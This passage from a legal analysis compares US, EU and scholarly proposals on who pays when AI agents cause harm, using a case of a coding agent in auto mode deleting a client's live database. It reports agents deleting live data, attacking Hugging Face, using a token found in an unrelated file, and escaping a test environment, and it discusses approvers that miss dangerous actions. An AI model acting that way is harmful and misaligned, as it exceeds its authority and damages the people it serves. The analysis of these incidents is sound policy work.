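In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed treating the development of some advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He would add punitive damages when a modest accident revealed a risk of a disaster too large for anyone to insure. His proposal targets catastrophes more than lost order records, but several of the bills would also impose strict liability.

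### The AI LEAD Act

The bill that would help the client most is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*. It would treat every AI system as a product under federal law, which would end the argument over whether an approver is a product or a service. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (congress.wiki lists it as S. 2937).

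Under the bill, a developer is a company that designs or produces the system. It could be liable for designing the system carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or supplying it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability for supplying a defective system is strict, so it applies even if the company "exercised all possible care" and the victim never bought anything from it.

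The definition of harm is unusually broad. It includes financial injury as well as property damage, so the client would not have to convince a court that its order records were property. The consumer with the $1,500 trip could also bring a claim but would still have to prove a defect.

A claimant who says the design was unreasonably dangerous must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For the client, the best candidate for such an alternative is still keeping a copy of each database before deleting it. The bill states this requirement for claims about careless design but not for strict liability, so courts would have to decide whether it applies to both. They could also infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects.

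The bill gives deployers much more protection. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for their own purposes, which includes the freelancer. A deployer would be liable as if they were the developer only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and using it as the developer intended counts as neither. Auto mode is the vendor's default, so leaving it on would be an intended use. Even if the freelancer ignored Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes, that would not be intentional misuse.

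A court would have to dismiss the freelancer from the federal case on request, as long as the vendor was in court and able to pay. If the vendor was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the freelancer could be held liable in its place, and could then try to recover the money from the vendor. The client could probably still sue the freelancer for breach of contract under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

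The bill would also bar a developer from using its terms to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability under the Act. A cap of $120 on a $200,000 loss looks unreasonable. It is less clear whether the bill would bar a term that makes the user reimburse the vendor, since the vendor would still be liable to the client and the user would then bear the cost.

The AI LEAD Act's findings and section headings refer to harm to businesses, but its section on lawsuits lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the summary by sponsors Durbin and Hawley, gives the same list. If the client runs its shop as a company, it might have no right to sue under a bill written partly for businesses like it.

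Vendors could fairly object that the bill covers financial injury, because it would set aside the usual limits on claims for pure economic loss without setting an obvious limit of its own. For example, the deletion of a booking system might cost hotels, airlines and restaurants money. The sponsors could answer that claimants must still prove that a defect or a failure of care was the proximate cause of their loss, a rule courts use to exclude remote losses. That rule would probably protect the vendor from the restaurants' claims but leave it liable to the client.

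According to the sponsors' summary, the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A client whose database disappeared this autumn could therefore sue under it within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.

### Liability for hacking

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill has been introduced. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the harm it covers is hacking by agents, and it would impose civil and criminal liability.

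*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Its developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both state attorneys general and federal prosecutors could bring cases.

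This would close part of the gap that Weil describes, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that the developer intended the attack. But "should have known" is a low standard for a crime, especially one that Murphy has said could send executives to prison. Criminal law usually requires something worse than carelessness. Nearly every capable coding agent can find security flaws, so the knowledge test would rarely protect anyone. The bill's supporters can reply that liability would depend mainly on safeguards, since a company that took reasonable precautions would commit no offence.

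A vendor accused of letting its agent hack could then argue in its defence that it used an approver, a program that checks risky commands before they run. The approver's published miss rates would be evidence of whether it was a reasonable safeguard.

The bill probably changes nothing for the client. The client had issued the login that the freelancer gave the agent, and it allowed access to the live database. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they have. The hacking law also covers intentional damage, but neither the freelancer nor Anthropic meant to delete the live database. The PocketOS deletion comes closer to hacking, because that agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

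### Making developers pay without fault

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc notes that a developer would be responsible for harm its agent caused even if the developer had taken reasonable care.

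The client is a third party in this sense. It would have to show only that the agent caused the loss and that the law compensates for a deleted database, and would no longer have to show that the vendor had been careless. Whether a permission prompt would have prevented the deletion might also no longer matter, because the vendor would be liable for what the agent did rather than for removing the prompt.

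Strict liability would cost vendors a lot, and they would pass some of the cost on to customers. The invented vendor's approver lets through 110 dangerous actions among 10 million a day. If each did $500 of harm on average, the total would be $55,000 a day, or just over half a cent per action reviewed. A developer whose agent sends 200 actions a day for review would account for about $33 of harm a month, more than the price of a $20 subscription. If a fifth of that harm fell on third parties, the vendor would owe them about $6.60 a month for each such customer.

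But those losses occur under any liability rule, and today third parties such as the client often bear them. A vendor that had to pay would look for any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, whether or not a court would have thought of it. A better criticism is that the vendor controls only some of the causes of harm. If it must pay in full even when a user gives the agent a vague instruction and a login with more access than it needs, the user has less reason to be careful. Letting the vendor recover part of the money from careless users would fix this, as long as that right didn't become another unlimited indemnity.

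Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill had one Republican backer in early December. Liability is a smaller part of this bill, which would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

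Other bills address the same incidents but would not provide compensation. In a statement published by Representative Trahan's office, Republican Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment as a reason to support the FRONTIER Act, which she said would bring transparency and accountability.

### Strict liability for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July for legislators to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A frontier model is a general-purpose system that was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is powerful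 enough to cause such harm.

Deployers and users would be exempt from liability under the proposal, and if several frontier developers were in the same chain, each would be liable for the whole loss. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own, a defense California's AB 316 already bars. It also could not make a smaller company reimburse it. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's labs, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto firms that can't test or repair the model.

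Both arguments apply to the client's situation, but the thresholds exclude it, since a loss of $200,000 is one five-thousandth of $1 billion. The institute responds that ordinary claims for negligence and defective products would continue alongside the new rule, which is meant for disasters with losses too large for any victim or insurer to absorb.

The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, so many small accidents might conceivably add up to meet them. The hypothetical approver above would let through about 40,000 dangerous actions a year. If each caused $25,000 of property damage, the damage would total $1 billion. But it is doubtful whether unrelated deletions on thousands of servers amount to one catastrophe, or whether data counts as property.

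### Duties for shopping agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill, S. 5051, is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. It mainly concerns competition, and would require large platforms to let users' AI agents shop, post and manage accounts for them on the same terms as the users themselves.

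In return, agents and their providers would owe users duties much like those a human agent owes. The one-page *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) lists a duty of loyalty and tight limits on the commercial use of personal data. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that agents would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. The FTC would register providers and could seek civil penalties, in some cases for each user affected.

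An approver that let an agent book an unwanted trip might breach the duty of care and the duty to follow instructions. But a civil penalty goes to the government, and the bill has no rule for dividing the loss among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract. The law firm's example is an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" that chooses one costing far more than the user expected.

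Warner's bill doesn't cover how agents work today. It is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate channel built for them, and doesn't address one that controls the user's browser and acts as the user, as the agent in the $1,500 case did. Supporters could argue that a clear duty helps even without a rule on compensation, because courts could use it as a standard of care, but this gap makes that argument less persuasive.

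### A shield for developers who disclose

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in June 2025 that would instead protect AI developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their products at work. PYMNTS reports that a developer would qualify only if it published key design specifications and a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails.

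The theory is that a trained professional who knows a tool's weaknesses should be responsible for using it. That suits a doctor who reads an AI system's suggested diagnosis better than a professional using an agent in auto mode, where the command runs before the professional sees it. Disclosure also doesn't compensate the patient or client, though Lummis can answer that the professional would still be liable to them and usually carries insurance.

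Programmers generally don't need a licence, so the shield would not protect the vendor from the client. The shield might protect the vendor if a law firm's agent deleted a client's files. The firm would then bear the loss, even though none of its lawyers approved the deletion.

### Europe's abandoned directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the EU's new product liability rules. Claimants would still have had to show fault under national law, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, though the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

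In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics had argued that the proposal would add another layer of rules when the product liability directive already covered software. Their argument does not account for businesses, because the product liability directive compensates only individuals, whereas companies could have used the proposed rules.

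A European client whose database was deleted is therefore among those who lost most from the directive's withdrawal. The directive would not have guaranteed compensation. A coding agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, and for systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. But a client that never saw the approver's policy or log would have had a good argument that causation was excessively difficult to prove.

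### Should courts look for intentions?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from the problem that Weil and Ohm describe. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that the law should treat an AI system as an agent that creates risks but can't intend anything. It should judge the people and companies behind the system by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, rather than look for a mental state in the software.

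Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. Some defamation claims require proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was, which makes little sense for a language model. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false statements. They also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

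That last principle suits approvers well. A web agency that would be liable for a careless employee who checks deletions should not avoid liability by using a program for the same job. The principle fits the vendor less well, because its approver mostly replaces the user, not the vendor's own staff. To hold the vendor liable, a court would still have to accept that the vendor had taken over the user's duty to check.

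One difficulty is deciding what reasonable care means for software. Anthropic's tester study showed that its approver does well compared with people, but the law's reasonable person is not the average person, who may be careless. Ayres and Balkin's standard also applies to the company's choices, so a court can ask whether Anthropic omitted a cheap safeguard without deciding how a reasonable program would behave. Under their approach, the client does not have to prove intent, but a negligence claim already doesn't require that.

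### Agency law as a guide to design

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when an AI agent acts for a user. The agent may have information that the user lacks, exceed its authority, or serve someone else's interests.

People deal with these problems in human agents by rewarding good work, watching the agent and punishing disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these methods transfer well to AI agents, which act quickly, at large scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure based on the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility would mean being able to tell which agents are operating and what they are doing.

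An approver is meant to solve the monitoring problem by adding another program, and Kolt's questions apply to that program as much as to the agent. Anthropic's classifier often has less information than the agent it checks, and Anthropic benefits from fewer interruptions.

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, so his argument holds even if, as sceptics can object, software can't be an agent in the legal sense. For the same reason, his analysis doesn't show how a judge should divide $200,000. A regulator could use it to decide what to request from a vendor, such as records of each approval and an account of whose interests the approver's policy serves.

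### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves, which it could do without making them legal persons with rights or property. They argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including the most important criminal and constitutional rules, and to refuse instructions to break them. They worry most about agents that will do anything for their users, especially agents that work for a government.

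This would partly answer Weil. If an agent has its own duty not to break into computers, an attack is unlawful whatever the developer intended, and a legislature could then hold the developer or the user liable for the breach. An approver could enforce such duties by blocking unlawful commands, much as auto mode already enforces its hard denials.

Laws are vague, and agents will misread them. But an agent that refuses whenever it sees a legal risk would be useless for much ordinary work. O'Keefe and colleagues can point out that employees also have to follow laws they don't fully understand, and manage by avoiding clear violations and asking about doubtful cases.

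The deleted database shows a different limit, which is that trying to obey the law doesn't help an agent that has the facts wrong. Deleting test databases at the owner's request is legal, and the agent believed, so far as a program can, that it was doing that.

### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, offer the most detailed answer to who should pay when an agent goes beyond its instructions. They ask who should decide whether a user may send an agent into an online account, and build a mathematical model with a user, an agent provider and a platform.

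If the platform can ban agents at will, users and providers hesitate to invest in them, because the platform could later block the agents or demand a share of the gains. Guaranteeing users the right to send an agent reduces that problem but leaves the provider too little reason to prevent harm to others. Under certified delegation, the platform may refuse only agents that fail a safety standard. Zhang and Xu's simulations favour this arrangement, though they illustrate the model and don't measure any real dispute.

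Zhang and Xu propose a liability rule that isn't derived from the model but rests on the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Agent providers would be liable for actions outside the authorised scope, unsafe automation under their control and missing logs. Users would be liable for malicious or fraudulent instructions, for misusing a compliant agent to break the law, and for knowingly overriding required warnings. A platform would be liable for careless security in its interface, and a certifier for a grossly negligent review. High-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification.

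Authorisation would have to be explicit, specific to a task and easy to withdraw. Permission to organise travel options, for example, would not automatically include permission to buy. Under that rule, the $1,500 trip would plainly be outside the scope of the user's authorisation, and the vendor would be responsible for it.

Zhang and Xu would require additional confirmation for high-risk actions, such as irreversible payments and deletion of important data. If the vendor's agent deleted the database without this confirmation, the vendor would probably have to pay. If the freelancer had knowingly clicked past a warning that named the live database, most of the responsibility would shift back to the freelancer. Yao's framework also calls for confirmation before high-risk actions, but Zhang and Xu link it more directly to who pays.

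Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification could easily go wrong. A lenient certifier would protect unsafe agents, a strict one could keep small companies out of the market, and platforms might use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. In response, Zhang and Xu propose published standards, appeals and regular updates, with independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with agent providers.

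The scheme also depends on knowing the scope of the user's permission, which users often leave unstated. Requiring them to state limits in advance would help, and Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that it would also prevent many of the mistakes. But some users would permit everything to save time, and an action permitted in general terms falls within the scope.

### What each proposal would do for the client

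The table assumes that the freelancer used the default settings, made a vague request and had a valid login to the server. It treats the vendor as the developer of the AI system.

| Proposal | Status | Result for the $200,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Vendor pays if the client proves a defect or carelessness. Financial loss counts, but a company may be unable to sue |
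| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Probably no claim, because the login was valid |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Vendor pays without proof of carelessness, if the loss is a covered harm |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Vendor may pay for the agent's unintended action |
| AI AGENT Act | Senate bill, July 2026 | No claim, because the bill concerns agents on consumer platforms |
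| Future of Life Institute bill | Model text, July 2026 | No new claim, because the loss is far too small |
| Lummis's bill | Senate bill, June 2025 | No change, because the freelancer is not a licensed professional |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Might have made the vendor's fault easier to prove |
| Ayres and Balkin | Scholarly proposal | Vendor and freelancer judged by objective standards, whatever the software "intended" |
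| Kolt | Scholarly proposal | No specific rule, but better records of the approval |
| Law-following AI | Scholarly proposal | Probably no claim, because the deletion broke no clear legal prohibition |
| Certified delegation | Scholarly proposal | Vendor pays if the deletion was out of scope or lacked the required confirmation |

The liability sections of the AI LEAD Act don't mention permission prompts, automated approval or default settings. The closest passage, in the bill's findings, describes AI as shifting decisions away from humans, "often without direct human oversight". The bill defines design broadly, so a court could still treat a default as part of a product's design. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill, and the accounts of the Hawley–Murphy bill by 葉 and Roll Call, don't mention approvers or defaults either.

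Warner's bill comes closest to regulating consent to delegation. The FTC would write standard terms for that consent, and the government's standards agency would identify or develop technical methods for recording limited consent and withdrawing it. The terms could require users to expressly choose automated approval, but nothing in the firm's account of the bill suggests that they must.

Zhang and Xu go further by requiring explicit authorisation, so a default that the user never noticed would not count. They also want logs of the user's own confirmations, but they don't discuss vendors whose software answers confirmation requests for the user. A statute based on their scheme would have to prohibit this or define when a program's answer is sufficient. Otherwise a vendor could meet a requirement for additional confirmation by having one AI model ask another.
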